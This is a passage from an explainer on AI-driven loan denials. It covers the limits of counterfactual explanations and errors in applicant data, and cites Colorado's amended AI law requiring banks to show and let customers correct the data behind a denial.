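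A statement about the past decision doesn't guarantee the outcome of the next one. Closing two accounts could change other entries in the file, such as the average age of the applicant's accounts, and the lender may have retrained its model by then. The statement also doesn't show that people with six accounts repay more reliably than people with eight.

Sometimes the data is wrong. If the missed payment belongs to someone with a similar name, the ranking at least includes it, but only the last account and the equation show that correcting it would reverse the decision. The applicant also has to see the record to discover the mistake. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and to give them a way to correct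 errors. Seeing and correcting the data would help this applicant more than any explanation of the formula.
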